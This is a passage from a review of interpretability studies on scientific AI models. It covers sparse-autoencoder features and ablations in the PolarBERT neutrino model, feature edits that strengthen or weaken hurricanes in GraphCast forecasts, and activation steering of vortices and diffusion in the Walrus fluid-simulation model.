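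A validated feature had to meet three conditions to count as causal for the direction head. Removing it had to increase the angular error by at least 0.05 degrees. That increase had to be at least two standard deviations above the average for 20 control features that were active about as often. It also had to be larger on events with the concept than on events without it, by more than the controls would explain.

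Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues call their validated features an "atlas", though the final summary lists only four. The first responds to bright, clean events, meaning those with a high total charge and few auxiliary pulses. Its AUROC was 0.91, or 0.79 after the strictest matching. A weaker feature also responds to clean events, and a third responds to events dominated by auxiliary pulses. The fourth, in layer 2, corresponds to depth in the detector. When the researchers trained three more dictionaries, the main clean feature had a counterpart that passed every check in two of them, but the auxiliary feature had no such counterpart in any.

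The direction head barely uses these features. Removing the bright-clean feature increased the angular error by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 for the controls. Removing all 194 features that weaken as auxiliary pulses increase made no real difference either, so the head was unlikely to be relying on many weak copies. Writing values from clean events into auxiliary ones, or the reverse, also had no more effect than the controls.

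This is less surprising given that the features describe the quality of an event, while the head predicts its direction. More than 200 features followed the neutrino's vertical angle, but none passed the matched tests, so the study doesn't identify what information the head uses to predict direction.

Removing one feature outside the atlas increased the error by 15.0 degrees on bright clean events and 10.9 degrees on dim ones. Strengthening it also increased the error, and predictions were best at its natural value. The feature's average strength rises with total charge, but its strength doesn't distinguish individual bright events from dim ones. If the head used it to measure brightness, one might expect a steadier change in one direction. More likely, it helps keep the summary within its normal range, and any large change to the feature breaks the prediction. A removal test alone would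 have made this feature look like the most important concept in the model.

To look for what the head does use, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues calculated how its output responds to a tiny change in each of the 256 numbers. They combined the results for 8,000 events and found one main axis, which accounted for 98 percent of the total sensitivity on separate events. This axis had little in common with any validated feature, or with the probe directions for charge, auxiliary pulses, vertical angle or error.

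For the typical event, this axis explained none of the head's sensitivity, and the average was only 14.9 percent, so it would be misleading to call the axis the mechanism behind most predictions. A minority of very sensitive events dominates the total. Pushing the summary along the axis changed the predicted direction, but this was nearly guaranteed because the researchers had chosen the axis for its effect on the head. The head depends on something without a simple physical name, but most of how the head works remains unexplained.

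The choice of dictionary doesn't seem to explain the mismatch. The team also trained four dictionaries to preserve the head's output, two of which didn't have to reconstruct the summary. All four contained features that affected the predicted direction, but none of these features matched a tested physical concept.

### An uncertainty head on the same summary

Event quality should help to predict the error in a neutrino's estimated direction, even though it may not reveal the direction itself. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues therefore trained a second head, a small neural network that takes the same 256 numbers as input, to predict the direction head's error. They kept PolarBERT and the direction head fixed.

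The new head predicts $\log(1 + \text{error in degrees})$. Removing the bright-clean feature raised this prediction by 0.31 on average, which multiplies $1 + \text{error}$ by about 1.36, so a predicted error of 9 degrees would become 12.6. Removing the 194 clean features raised the prediction by 0.78. Removing 135 features that strengthen with auxiliary pulses lowered it by 0.085, which also makes sense, since the events then look less noisy. All of these effects were larger than their controls and recurred in all four dictionaries.

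The same edit to the same summary thus had almost no effect on one head and a large effect on the other. This helps rule out that the edit was too weak to remove anything. It also shows that the claim that a foundation model uses a feature is incomplete unless one says which head uses it.

The uncertainty head lets physicists select events with low predicted error, though it doesn't improve any individual direction estimate. The median error was 51.3 degrees across all events. Keeping the 20 percent with the lowest predicted error reduced it to 3.2 degrees, while keeping the 20 percent with the highest total charge, the best single detector observable, reduced it only to 20.2 degrees. When half of the events were kept, the medians were 11.2 degrees using predicted error and 37.7 degrees using total charge.

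The interpretability work contributed almost nothing to this accuracy. The head takes the raw summary as input, not the sparse-autoencoder features, so training it didn't require a dictionary. Linear regression on the summary did practically as well, with a median of 3.16 degrees compared with 3.15 for the neural network. A linear classifier trained to separate accurate predictions from inaccurate ones reached 3.41. The bright-clean feature was a poor selector on its own, because it is active on only about 14 percent of events and can't rank the rest. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues concede that a black-box regressor might be about as accurate, and the head they trained is arguably a black-box regressor itself.

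Total charge alone is also a weak predictor of accuracy compared with PolarBERT's summary. A classifier that combined five simple measurements, including total charge and the share of auxiliary pulses, separated the most accurate quarter of predictions from the least accurate with an AUROC of 0.787. A linear probe on the summary reached 0.925. The summary therefore contains useful information beyond those measurements, but a linear probe was enough to find it.

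A simpler method could have found even the link with event quality. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the summaries vary most, and one of these directions separated clean events with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.91 for the bright-clean feature. The two methods did about equally well on auxiliary events. The dictionary's advantage was that it gave clean and auxiliary events separate features, which the researchers could remove one at a time.

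The interpretability work did provide a reason to try the second head and a partial explanation of how it works. The reason was helpful but hardly necessary, since physicists already expected bright, clean events to be easier to reconstruct. The explanation may be more useful, because nobody knows the true direction in real data, so it is reassuring that the selection depends partly on brightness and cleanliness and not only on quirks of the simulation. But no single feature tracked the error, and the head may still depend on such quirks too.

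A probe could read an event's total charge from PolarBERT with an $R^2$ of 0.997 before the model was fine-tuned to predict directions, and 0.960 afterwards. Training for one task had slightly degraded information that another head might need. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues propose monitoring validated features during fine-tuning to protect such information, but they haven't yet tested the idea.

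## Strengthening and weakening features in a weather model

GraphCast uses each six-hour forecast as the input for the next, so an edit at one step affects the rest of the forecast, whereas PolarBERT makes one prediction per event, so an edit to its summary affects only that prediction. Two studies used edits to GraphCast to make forecast hurricanes stronger or weaker. MacMillan and Ouellette asked whether the edited storms were still physically plausible. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, asked whether the edits brought the forecast storms closer to those that occurred.

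### Sea ice, atmospheric rivers and cyclones

Both studies use the same dictionary. MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast for one step from each six-hourly snapshot in 40 years of data and collected about 2.4 billion activations from the eighth of its 16 layers. They trained TopK autoencoders of several sizes on these activations. For the hurricane experiments, they used one with 4,096 features, 32 of which are active at each point of the map.

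To find features without labels, MacMillan and Ouellette looked for activity that rises and falls regularly. Some features follow the time of day, such as one that is active over dry regions in the early morning. Others follow the seasons, including the Arctic sea-ice feature and an Antarctic counterpart. Since GraphCast receives no ice data, they suggest that it infers the ice from other variables. This is plausible, because winter air is much colder over ice than over open water. But a feature for cold polar air would also grow and shrink with the seasons, and could match the ice record without representing ice. Testing the feature on years when ice and air temperature departed from their usual relationship would help distinguish the two explanations.

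As a control, the researchers trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its features also had daily and yearly rhythms, so a rhythm alone doesn't show that GraphCast has learned anything. Among the 20 most active features, those from the random network mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while those from the trained network resembled weather patterns. The researchers made this comparison by eye, and a cyclone-detection score for the random network would have been more informative.

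For cyclones, MacMillan and Ouellette used maps on which people had marked storms between 2019 and 2021. They fitted a separate logistic probe with a balanced loss to each feature and each neuron. These probes produced the F1 scores given earlier, 0.48 for the best feature (number 3243) and 0.01 for the best neuron. The scores may overstate the feature's advantage, because balanced probes raise many false alarms when the event is rare. The probe in the earlier example found 90 percent of the places with cyclones, yet its F1 would be only about 0.02. A TopK feature avoids this problem because it is zero at most places.

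Neurons did much better on atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air. The best neuron scored 0.30, which was competitive with the features' scores, perhaps because atmospheric rivers are closely tied to water vapour. For blocking highs, no feature in a dictionary of any size scored above 0.1, although Cheon's heatwave feature in SONNY overlapped with a blocking high.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, tested whether the cyclone feature depends on one particular training run. They trained five dictionaries on layer 8 with the same settings but different random starting points. All five had a feature that followed cyclones, with a median F1 between 0.345 and 0.512. The best feature led the next best by 0.308 in one dictionary but by only 0.027 in another. Editing the best cyclone feature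 might therefore change most of the cyclone information in one dictionary and much less in another. Both steering studies used a single dictionary, so it is unclear how much their results depend on that choice.

The match also varies over a storm's life. For Hurricane Dorian in 2019, the feature Liu and colleagues followed was weak and patchy while the storm was forming, but its F1 reached 0.85 when the storm was strong. Multiplying such a feature would therefore have little effect on a young storm.

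Liu and colleagues also compared the best feature in each layer with the storm's position at the time of the input and six hours later. Up to layer 7, the features matched the earlier position at least as well as the later one, but from layer 8 on they matched the later position better. The features therefore begin to describe the forecast storm at roughly layer 8, which makes that layer a reasonable place to edit the storm.

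### Turning Hurricane Ida up and down

MacMillan and Ouellette ran a ten-day forecast of 40 steps, starting on 28 August 2021, as Hurricane Ida was beginning to intensify rapidly. At every step they multiplied feature 3243 by a fixed factor and added back the autoencoder's error, so that only the feature changed. They tried factors of 0.5, 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05, 1.1 and 1.5.

Each increase in the factor gave Ida stronger winds and a lower central pressure. With every factor except 1.5, the storm kept roughly the same track and weakened over land as a hurricane should. At 1.5, it grew out of control and became physically impossible. MacMillan and Ouellette report that the other cyclones they tested responded similarly.

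The repetition probably explains the runaway storm. A stronger storm activates the feature more at the next step, and the edit then multiplies this higher activation again. If GraphCast passed on the full increase every time, a factor of 1.5 would make the feature about five times as strong after four steps, or one day, since $1.5^4 \approx 5.1$. A factor of 1.05 would make it only about 1.2 times as strong. GraphCast evidently passes on only part of the increase, since otherwise even the small factors would have had enormous effects after ten days. Even so, a factor that is harmless in a single step can be too large when the edit is repeated over all forty steps of the forecast.

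This is good evidence that the feature's direction can control the strength of a forecast hurricane. It is weaker evidence that the direction is special, because MacMillan and Ouellette didn't compare it with random directions or with other features that are active in storms. Editing a feature for low pressure in general, for example, might have had a similar effect.

### Does the edited storm obey physics?

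MacMillan and Ouellette checked the edited forecasts against three physical rules. One is the conservation of mass:

$$\nabla_h \cdot \mathbf{v}_h + \frac{\partial \omega}{\partial p} = 0$$

The first term is the rate at which air spreads out horizontally. The second is the rate at which vertical motion $\omega$ changes with pressure $p$, which is used as the height coordinate. If horizontal winds bring more air into a region than they take out, the extra air has to leave upwards or downwards.

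Hydrostatic balance connects the temperature of a layer of air with its thickness, because warm air takes up more room:

$$\bar{T}_v = \frac{g\,(Z_2 - Z_1)}{R_d \ln(p_1/p_2)}$$

$Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the heights of the layer's bottom and top, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the pressures there, $R_d$ is the gas constant for dry air, 287, and $\bar{T}_v$ is the layer's average temperature, adjusted slightly for moisture. Air pressure is usually measured in hectopascals (hPa) and averages about 1,013 hPa at sea level. If the forecast puts the 400 hPa surface 1,697 metres above the 500 hPa surface, the air between them should average 260 kelvin. If the forecast temperature is 262 kelvin, the mismatch is 2 kelvin.

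The third check is the balance of forces around the eye, given in the first section, which relates the wind to the slope of a pressure surface. For a wind of 40 metres per second 100 kilometres from the eye of a storm at Ida's latitude, the surface must rise by about 1.9 metres per kilometre away from the eye. If the wind increases by 20 percent, the slope must increase by about 40 percent, because the main term depends on the square of the wind speed. An edit that scaled the wind and the pressure pattern by the same percentage would fail this check.

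With moderate edits, the forecasts largely passed all three checks. This is better than one might expect from a crude multiplication halfway through the network, and it means the edit did more than increase the forecast wind speeds. However, the mass and hydrostatic checks use averages, which could hide a problem in a small area near the eye. Hydrostatic balance is also only approximate inside a hurricane, where air accelerates upwards.

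A forecast can pass these checks and still be inaccurate. The weakened and strengthened versions of Ida were all roughly consistent with the same equations, although at most one of them could match the actual storm.

### A feature with no weather in it

GraphCast's internal map is a mesh built from an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces. Its designers split each triangle into four smaller ones, in six rounds. Points from the early rounds keep their long-distance links, so they have more links than their neighbours. MacMillan and Ouellette found features whose activity follows this pattern of points and often seems unrelated to the weather. They saw these features as a possible flaw, since a storm should ideally develop the same way wherever it lies on the mesh.

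Gu and Last identified mesh-locked features by shifting all the input fields east or west by a fixed angle, such as 90 degrees. A hurricane feature should move with the hurricane, while a mesh-locked feature stays at the same points. Six features clearly stayed in place at all five angles they tried.

They then set features to zero throughout 48-hour forecasts from six starting dates in 2020. They measured the error in the height of the 500 hPa surface, a standard summary of large-scale weather about five and a half kilometres up. Removing one mesh-locked feature raised the global error by 1.50 metres, or 19 percent. Removing a feature that covered a similar area but was tied to land had almost no effect. Removing a vorticity feature also changed the global error little, although it strongly affected the forecast near where the feature was active. Removing any one of many other mesh-locked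 features had a smaller effect than removing the first, particularly if the feature covered fewer points.

Gu and Last conclude that a feature can be important to a forecast without having a physical meaning. An audit that looks only for features with meteorological names could therefore miss important parts of a weather model. It is less clear why this feature matters, because Gu and Last ablated it by setting it to zero, which can damage a forecast even if the feature carries no information about today's weather. Setting the feature to its usual value at each mesh point would be a better test. If the forecast stayed the same, GraphCast would need those usual values but not the feature's departures from them.

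The land feature is partial evidence against this objection, since its pattern is also fixed. But Gu and Last matched their controls on coverage and mesh connections, not on strength, so the mesh-locked feature may have been a larger part of the activation.

They themselves suggest another possible explanation, that mesh-locked features help carry information between distant regions. In an early test, they removed one such feature while amplifying a vorticity feature. If the suggestion were right, the removal should have weakened the vorticity edit's effect far from the storm, but it made almost no difference.

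### Changing only what the storm adds

For their hurricane experiments, Gu and Last looked for features linked to deep convection, in which warm, moist air rises and releases heat, and to the spin of the air at low levels. Both processes help cyclones intensify. They compared where each feature is active with weather fields from ERA5 and named the feature after the field most strongly associated with it. To rule out chance matches, they repeated the comparison after rotating the feature's pattern to 127 other positions around the globe. Their convection feature is active where air is rising unusually strongly. They stress that this is an association and that the feature may not represent convection itself.

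They then edited the feature's strength $f$ according to

$$f' = f + (\alpha - 1)\max(f - f_{\text{normal}},\, 0)$$

where $f_{\text{normal}}$ is its typical strength at the same place and time of year without a storm. Suppose the strength is 5 and the normal value is 2. The storm accounts for the extra 3, and with $\alpha = 2.5$ the edit adds 1.5 times that amount:

$$f' = 5 + 1.5 \times 3 = 9.5$$

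Multiplying the whole feature by 2.5, as in the Ida experiment, would give 12.5. Setting $\alpha = 1$ changes nothing, and setting $\alpha = 0$ lowers the strength to its normal value of 2. If the strength is below normal, the edit does not change it. The formula therefore does not amplify activity that would be present on a calm day.

Gu and Last applied this edit to forecasts of seven storms that had intensified rapidly: Wilma (2005), Haiyan (2013), Patricia (2015), Michael (2018), Haishen and Goni (both 2020), and Ida (2021). They made the edit within 1,500 kilometres of each storm's starting position, at each of the 16 steps of a four-day forecast.

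They first weakened the features by setting $\alpha$ to zero. Restoring the convection feature to its normal level reduced the fall in the storm's central pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa, and restoring the vorticity feature reduced it by 3.0 hPa. Restoring control features that are active equally often around the globe reduced it by less than 0.1 hPa.

Inside the storms, these controls were only about 2 percent as strong as the group of convection features, so applying the same formula to them barely changed the activations. The comparison therefore shows only that features with little activity in storms have little effect on storms. A better control would be an unrelated feature that is strongly active in the same place.

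In the second kind of control, Gu and Last made edits as large as the real ones, but in five random directions. They ran this control for the convection group but not for the vorticity feature, and they don't give the results. So the experiments show that both features can affect intensification, but not how much the effect depends on these particular directions.

### The best strength, chosen in hindsight

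GraphCast tends to underestimate rapid intensification, and strengthening the features might help correct this. Gu and Last measured the error in each storm's minimum sea-level pressure during intensification, using ERA5 as the reference. They tried values of $\alpha$ up to 3. At the best value for each storm, the convection edit reduced the error by a median of 51 percent and the vorticity edit by 42 percent.

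The best value of $\alpha$ for convection ranged from 1.25 for Haiyan to 3 for Michael, Goni and Wilma. With $\alpha = 3$, Michael's error fell by 75 percent, but Haiyan's became more than five times as large. The forecast for Patricia hardly changed at any setting. A forecaster can't pick the best value for each storm, because that requires knowing how strong the storm will become.

Gu and Last therefore ran a fairer test, in which they chose $\alpha$ for each storm using only the other six. They compared this with bias correction, a standard statistical method that adjusts a model's output without changing the model. For each storm, they calculated the average error in the forecasts for the other six at each forecast time and subtracted it from the forecast pressure. For example, if the other storms' three-day forecasts were 8 hPa too high on average, they would subtract 8 hPa from this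 storm's three-day forecast.

The table gives the resulting errors in hPa.

| Storm | No edit | Convection, best α in hindsight | Convection, α from other storms | Vorticity, α from other storms | Bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 8.87 | 2.59 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 3.96 |
| Michael | 6.40 | 1.62 | 5.72 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| Haishen | 4.87 | 2.37 | 12.88 | 3.90 | 2.70 |
| Goni | 4.71 | 1.98 | 3.73 | 2.40 | 1.05 |
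| Haiyan | 1.81 | 1.23 | 7.54 | 1.47 | 1.98 |
| Patricia | 6.56 | 6.44 | 6.50 | 3.81 | 2.28 |
| Wilma | 11.37 | 8.94 | 9.69 | 6.74 | 7.25 |
| Median | 6.40 | 2.37 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 2.28 |

Without hindsight, the convection edit gave a higher median error than no edit (7.43 hPa against 6.40). It improved the predictions for five of the seven storms, though only slightly for Patricia, and made those for Haishen and Haiyan much worse. Forecasters therefore shouldn't expect the headline improvement of 51 percent, which shows only how much the feature can affect a storm.

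The vorticity edit did much better. The same value, $\alpha = 3$, was best for every set of six storms, and it reduced the error for all seven. It was also the largest value tested, so a larger one might do better. With $\alpha$ fixed at 3, the median reduction was still 42 percent, so that figure hardly depends on choosing $\alpha$ in hindsight.

Bias correction had a slightly lower median error than the vorticity edit, 2.28 hPa against 2.54, and was better for four of the seven storms. Seven storms are too few to establish which method is better. The unedited error for Haishen differs by 0.28 hPa between the two sets of runs, which is about as large as the difference between the two methods' medians. The vorticity edit did about as well as one of the simplest corrections available.

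Gu and Last note that the comparison favours bias correction, which learned only from storms that intensified rapidly. But they also chose $\alpha$ using only such storms. A forecaster doesn't know which storms will intensify, and either method could turn an ordinary storm into a false alarm. The edit might be safer because it adds little where the feature is weak, while bias correction subtracts the same amount from every storm. Testing both methods on storms that stayed weak would settle this.

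Gu and Last also amplified a group of three convection features in a further five cyclones, all in the Southern Hemisphere, using $\alpha = 2$ throughout. The error fell by 70 percent for Marcus, 38 for Veronica, 30 for Fantala and 5 for Harold, and rose by 9 percent for Winston. These results are encouraging, but there is no bias correction to compare them with, and the group of features may behave differently from the single feature in the table.

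### The reference storms are too weak

Everything in the table is measured against ERA5, which GraphCast was trained to reproduce. ERA5's grid is too coarse to capture the small, intense centre of a cyclone. According to Gu and Last, its minimum pressures for these seven storms are more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements. A forecast that matched ERA5 perfectly would therefore still miss most of the storms' exceptional intensity.

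The errors in the table are small compared with this gap. Without any edit, the median difference between GraphCast and ERA5 was 6.4 hPa. The gap also makes some of the failures harder to judge. The convection edit made Haishen and Haiyan deeper than they were in ERA5, which counted as an error, but the real storms were also deeper than in ERA5. Scoring the forecasts against measured pressures could change the ranking of the methods.

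Other AI weather models share this problem. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024) compares four AI models, including GraphCast, on Northern Hemisphere cyclones from 2023. They forecast storm tracks about as well as the best operational models, but their intensity forecasts were worse than even the simplest ones, which rely on past averages and the storm's current state. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) concludes that models trained to imitate ERA5 currently cannot directly produce intensities consistent with the measured records.

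Output correction can address this directly because it can learn from measured storms. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) applied it to AIFS, the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Their correction uses AIFS's forecast fields around a storm and some information about the storm's observed state to predict the error in the forecast intensity. They trained it on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on 70 storms from 2025.

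The correction reduced the average error in maximum wind speed from 28.9 to 10.8 knots, and the error in central pressure from 11.6 to 7.9 hPa. In cases of rapid intensification, the pressure error fell from 38.0 to 18.8 hPa. In the North Atlantic and East Pacific, where the US National Hurricane Center issues official forecasts, the wind errors were 11.0 knots for the corrected model and 10.7 for the official forecasts, a difference that was not statistically significant. An AI coding agent built the correction in a few hours under the direction of one scientist.

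These figures can't be compared directly with those of Gu and Last, who used a different model, storms and reference. Still, they show what a well-designed correction can do without any knowledge of the network's features. Similarly, in *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone intensity inaccurately on its own, but a good correction made it at least as good as much more sophisticated models.

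### What editing can offer that correction cannot

A bias correction that lowers only a storm's central pressure, say by 10 hPa, leaves the winds, the rainfall and the storm's later development unchanged. The forecast then no longer satisfies the balance of forces around the eye. An edit inside GraphCast changes the state from which the next step starts, so the wind, pressure and surrounding weather can develop together. A consistent forecast of the whole storm is more useful than a corrected pressure for predicting which streets will flood.

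Gu and Last make this argument, but they score only the minimum pressure. They don't show that the winds, rain or track improved, or that the edited storms passed the physical checks. MacMillan and Ouellette ran such checks, but on a different feature and with mostly weaker edits. A natural next step would be to run these checks on storms edited with the vorticity feature at $\alpha = 3$.

Gu and Last also argue that editing locates the error in specific, interpretable features, but an edit can reduce an error that those features didn't cause. For example, amplifying a vorticity feature can deepen a storm that GraphCast had made too weak for some other reason, such as the blurring of small details.

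They did look at how GraphCast's own cyclone feature changed during the forecast for Ida. After 48 hours, the feature's total strength near the storm was about 115 in the ordinary forecast and 213 when they fed the model ERA5 data at every step instead of its own forecasts. Doubling the convection features raised it from about 115 to 163, and doubling the vorticity features raised it to 190. These increases don't show that the edits repaired the missing part of the model's representation. All of these features are in layer 8, so an edit to one can affect the cyclone feature only through the next step's input, and a stronger forecast storm would activate the cyclone feature more, whatever had made it stronger.

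Gu and Last also tried a more direct repair. They calculated the difference between GraphCast's layer-8 activations when it received ERA5 data and when it received its own forecasts, then added this difference to the activations during a forecast. Using the average difference from the other six storms reduced the error in five of the seven cases. Using the storm's own difference, which should have been a better match, reduced it in only four. They regard the test as inconclusive.

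For now, the best reason to prefer editing may be that it can create scenarios. A planner who wants to see a somewhat stronger Ida needs consistent fields of wind, rain and pressure, which correcting a single number can't provide. The scenario doesn't have to match what happened, so the difficulty of choosing $\alpha$ matters less. But multiplying a feature by 1.1 doesn't indicate how likely the resulting storm is, whereas ordinary forecasts give at least a rough guide if, for example, 3 out of 100 with slightly different starting points produce a storm of that strength. Editing could produce examples of severe storms with little computation, but planners would still need another method to decide how seriously to take each one.

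## Two ways of studying one fluid-simulation model

In the GraphCast studies, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features and then edited them. For Walrus, a fluid-simulation model, one team tried steering and another tried reading the activations with a sparse autoencoder. The steering seemed to work very well, but the features were hard to interpret.

Walrus is a transformer with 1.3 billion weights from the research group Polymathic AI. It learned from nineteen kinds of simulation, in fields including astrophysics, acoustics and ordinary fluid flow. It takes a series of snapshots and predicts how the next one will differ from the last.

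Both teams worked mainly with shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other. The boundary between two layers can stay smooth or roll up into vortices. The simulations follow two equations:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + u\cdot\nabla u = -\nabla p + \nu\nabla^2 u, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial t} + u\cdot\nabla s = D\,\nabla^2 s$$

Here $u$ is the velocity, $p$ the pressure and $\nu$ the viscosity. The tracer $s$ behaves like a dye, and $D$ sets how fast it spreads on its own. The tracer doesn't appear in the first equation, so it has no effect on the flow that carries it.

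### From two averages to a direction

Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, collected activations from the last of Walrus's 40 blocks, just before the decoder. They listed 18 shear-flow simulations with vortices and 10 with smooth flow. They normalised the activations, averaged them within each group and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}_{\text{vortex}} - \text{mean}_{\text{smooth}}$$

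This gives a separate vector for every place on the grid and every moment in the input, so $\Delta$ also records where the vortices tended to be. To steer, they added it to the activation $a$ with strength $\alpha$:

$$a' = a + \alpha\,\|a\|^2\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

They then rescaled $a'$ to the original length of $a$ and repeated the edit at every step of the forecast. The squared lengths in the formula are probably a misprint for ordinary lengths, because squaring would make the added vector longer when the two groups differ less. With ordinary lengths, $\alpha = 0.4$ adds a vector 40 percent as long as the activation. If that vector is at right angles to the activation, the edit rotates the activation by about 22 degrees.

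Fear and colleagues also made a simpler version by averaging $\Delta$ over all positions. They added the resulting single vector at every position, so this version can't contain the spatial pattern of a vortex.

### Removing a vortex and creating one

Subtracting the direction from a flow with two large vortices gradually removed them as $\alpha$ rose from 0.3 to 1. The edit could have done this by shrinking the changes Walrus predicts, rather than by acting on vortices specifically. The simulation starts with smooth layers, so smaller changes would leave the flow close to that state, whatever the direction meant.

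Internò and colleagues explain why this could happen in networks that predict changes. Common training practices tend to make the decoder predict no change when the activation is zero. Fear and colleagues kept the activation's length constant, so it was never zero, but they could still have rotated it towards a direction that has little effect on the decoder's output.

Creating a vortex is stronger evidence because freezing the flow can't produce one. When Fear and colleagues added the direction to a smooth flow, values of $\alpha$ up to about 0.4 produced slight rotation, and values from 0.4 to 0.5 produced well-formed vortices.

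Even so, they report no comparison with random directions, and that comparison matters more for shear flow than for most systems. At high Reynolds numbers, where viscosity is weak compared with the motion, the boundary between layers is unstable and a small disturbance can grow into a vortex. Fear and colleagues found that a flow close to forming vortices needed only a small push, so a random push might also have worked.

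Another doubt is that adding the full version of $\Delta$, an average picture of vortices, just before the decoder comes close to drawing a vortex on the output. The single averaged vector avoids this problem and still produced a vortex, although it was smaller and less well-formed despite a higher $\alpha$ of 0.7.

It is also unclear how separate the test flows were from the data used to compute the direction. The flow in the vortex-removal experiment has a Reynolds number and a Schmidt number (the ratio $\nu/D$) that appear on the list of smooth simulations, while the flow in the vortex-creation experiment has a pair of values from the list of simulations with vortices. Different starting conditions could explain this mismatch, since the same pair of values can produce either kind of flow, but Fear and colleagues don't identify the individual runs.

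Fear and colleagues do not establish how the vortex arises. Steering might introduce a realistic disturbance whose growth Walrus simulates correctly, make Walrus follow altered but consistent physics, or just make the output look more like a vortex. Steering for only the first few steps would help distinguish these possibilities. After the steering stops, a realistic vortex should keep developing, while a cosmetic one should fade or break up.

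### Diffusion and speed

For diffusion, Fear and colleagues compared simulations with the same viscosity but different values of $D$. Their tables list two such simulations, one with a $D$ fifty times higher than the other's. Adding the resulting direction blurred the boundary in the dye, and subtracting it sharpened the boundary.

Adding the direction also spread out the regions of low pressure and smoothed the differences in velocity. In the equations, changing $D$ affects only the dye, so the velocity and pressure should have stayed exactly the same. This suggests that the steered flows are not physical, although Fear and colleagues count the smoother gradients as an encouraging sign that they are. The direction behaves more like extra viscosity, or a general blur, than like the quantity that distinguished the two simulations.

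To find the speed direction, they compared the same simulations at two sampling rates, because using every second snapshot makes a flow appear twice as fast. Adding this direction made a vortex form earlier, and subtracting it delayed the vortex.

This result is plausible, but the model may not need a concept of time to produce it. Walrus predicts changes, so anything that makes every predicted change a little larger will speed up the simulation. Multiplying the output by 1.1 would be a simple comparison. If it had the same effect, the direction might do little more than scale the predicted changes.

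### Steering other systems

Fear and colleagues next added the directions from shear flow to three other kinds of simulation, mostly with an $\alpha$ of 0.1 or −0.1. They usually got more natural results with the averaged vector.

| System | Direction | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid heated from below | Vortex | Convection starts earlier and grows larger | Less convection |
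| Compressible gases | Vortex | More and larger rotating features, especially at shock fronts | Fewer and smaller ones |
| Compressible gases | Speed | Shock fronts move faster | Shock fronts move slower |
| Two reacting chemicals | Vortex | Moving spots turn into spirals | Not described |

The gas results are the most convincing because the edit had its effect at shock fronts, where real gases tend to develop vortices. The speed direction had a less specific effect, since it also created rotating features along one of the fronts. In the heated fluid, convection changed moderately, but the pressure changed much more.

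The chemical result surprised Fear and colleagues most, because nothing in that system flows. They suggest that Walrus has an abstract representation of rotation or spiralling. However, the same chemicals form spirals by themselves under other settings, and The Well, the collection that supplied most of Walrus's training data, includes such cases. The push may just have switched Walrus from one learned pattern to another. If the diffusion direction or a random one also turned the spots into spirals, there would be little reason to think Walrus has a shared concept of rotation.

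A shared direction would not mean that the model's physics transfers well. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, tested five similar models, though not Walrus, on eight kinds of equation. Even under conditions that resembled the training data, a model's error could vary by a factor of ten to a hundred between equations. In 15 of 40 comparisons, a pretrained model did worse than a model of the same size trained from scratch.

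### Where the steering breaks down

Fear and colleagues judged their results largely by eye, from selected frames. They didn't count how often steering succeeded or measure the strength of the vortices. But Walrus makes errors that the eye can't see. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) found that Walrus's ordinary one-step forecasts look the same as the real simulation but have too little energy in medium-sized flow structures and too much in small ones. A steered flow could look realistic and still have larger errors of this kind than an ordinary forecast.

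Steering was also less able to produce vortices realistically when the starting flow was further from the vortex regime. These flows needed a higher $\alpha$, and their pressure and vertical velocity were badly distorted by the time a vortex appeared, if one appeared at all.

Adding and subtracting the full, position-by-position version of $\Delta$ often had mirrored effects. Subtracting it from a shear flow swapped high and low pressure, whereas weakening the vortex should have reduced the pressure differences. In the heated fluid, adding and subtracting it both increased convection. A likely reason is that subtracting an average pattern of vortices adds its negative, which is still a strong pattern. The averaged vector didn't invert the shear-flow fields, so its effects fit better with the idea that it acts as a single control for vorticity.

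### Ranking features by enstrophy

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained a TopK autoencoder on block 20, halfway through Walrus. The autoencoder has 22,528 features, 32 of which are active at each position. The researchers didn't steer or ablate any features.

To find features related to the flow's rotation, they used enstrophy, the squared vorticity $\omega$ (local spin) added up over the whole area:

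$$\mathcal{E} = \int \omega^2\, dA$$

Doubling the spin everywhere quadruples the enstrophy. Across snapshots of a reference simulation, the best feature's total activation over the grid had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the enstrophy. A rank correlation depends only on whether the two quantities rise and fall in the same order.

To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the enstrophy values in time 100 times, which gave a threshold of 0.30. About 10 percent of all features exceeded it (6 percent according to one of their figures). That is well over a thousand features, so passing the threshold is weak evidence about any one of them.

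Shuffling data in time is too easy a test for quantities that change smoothly. It tests only whether the data have some structure in time, as *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure* explains for experiments on human attention. Unrelated series with such structure often match. For example, in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, separate runs of the same predator–prey model are often correlated, although neither affects the other.

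Enstrophy makes this problem worse. Nothing stirs the fluid in these simulations, and in two dimensions viscosity can then only reduce the enstrophy:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{E}}{dt} = -2\nu\int |\nabla\omega|^2\, dA$$

If enstrophy falls at every step, ranking the snapshots by enstrophy just puts them in time order. A correlation of 0.85 then shows only that a feature's total activation declined fairly steadily during the run. The feature could be tracking the mixing of the dye, or anything else that fades. Enstrophy isn't specific to vortices either, because smooth layers that slide past each other also have vorticity.

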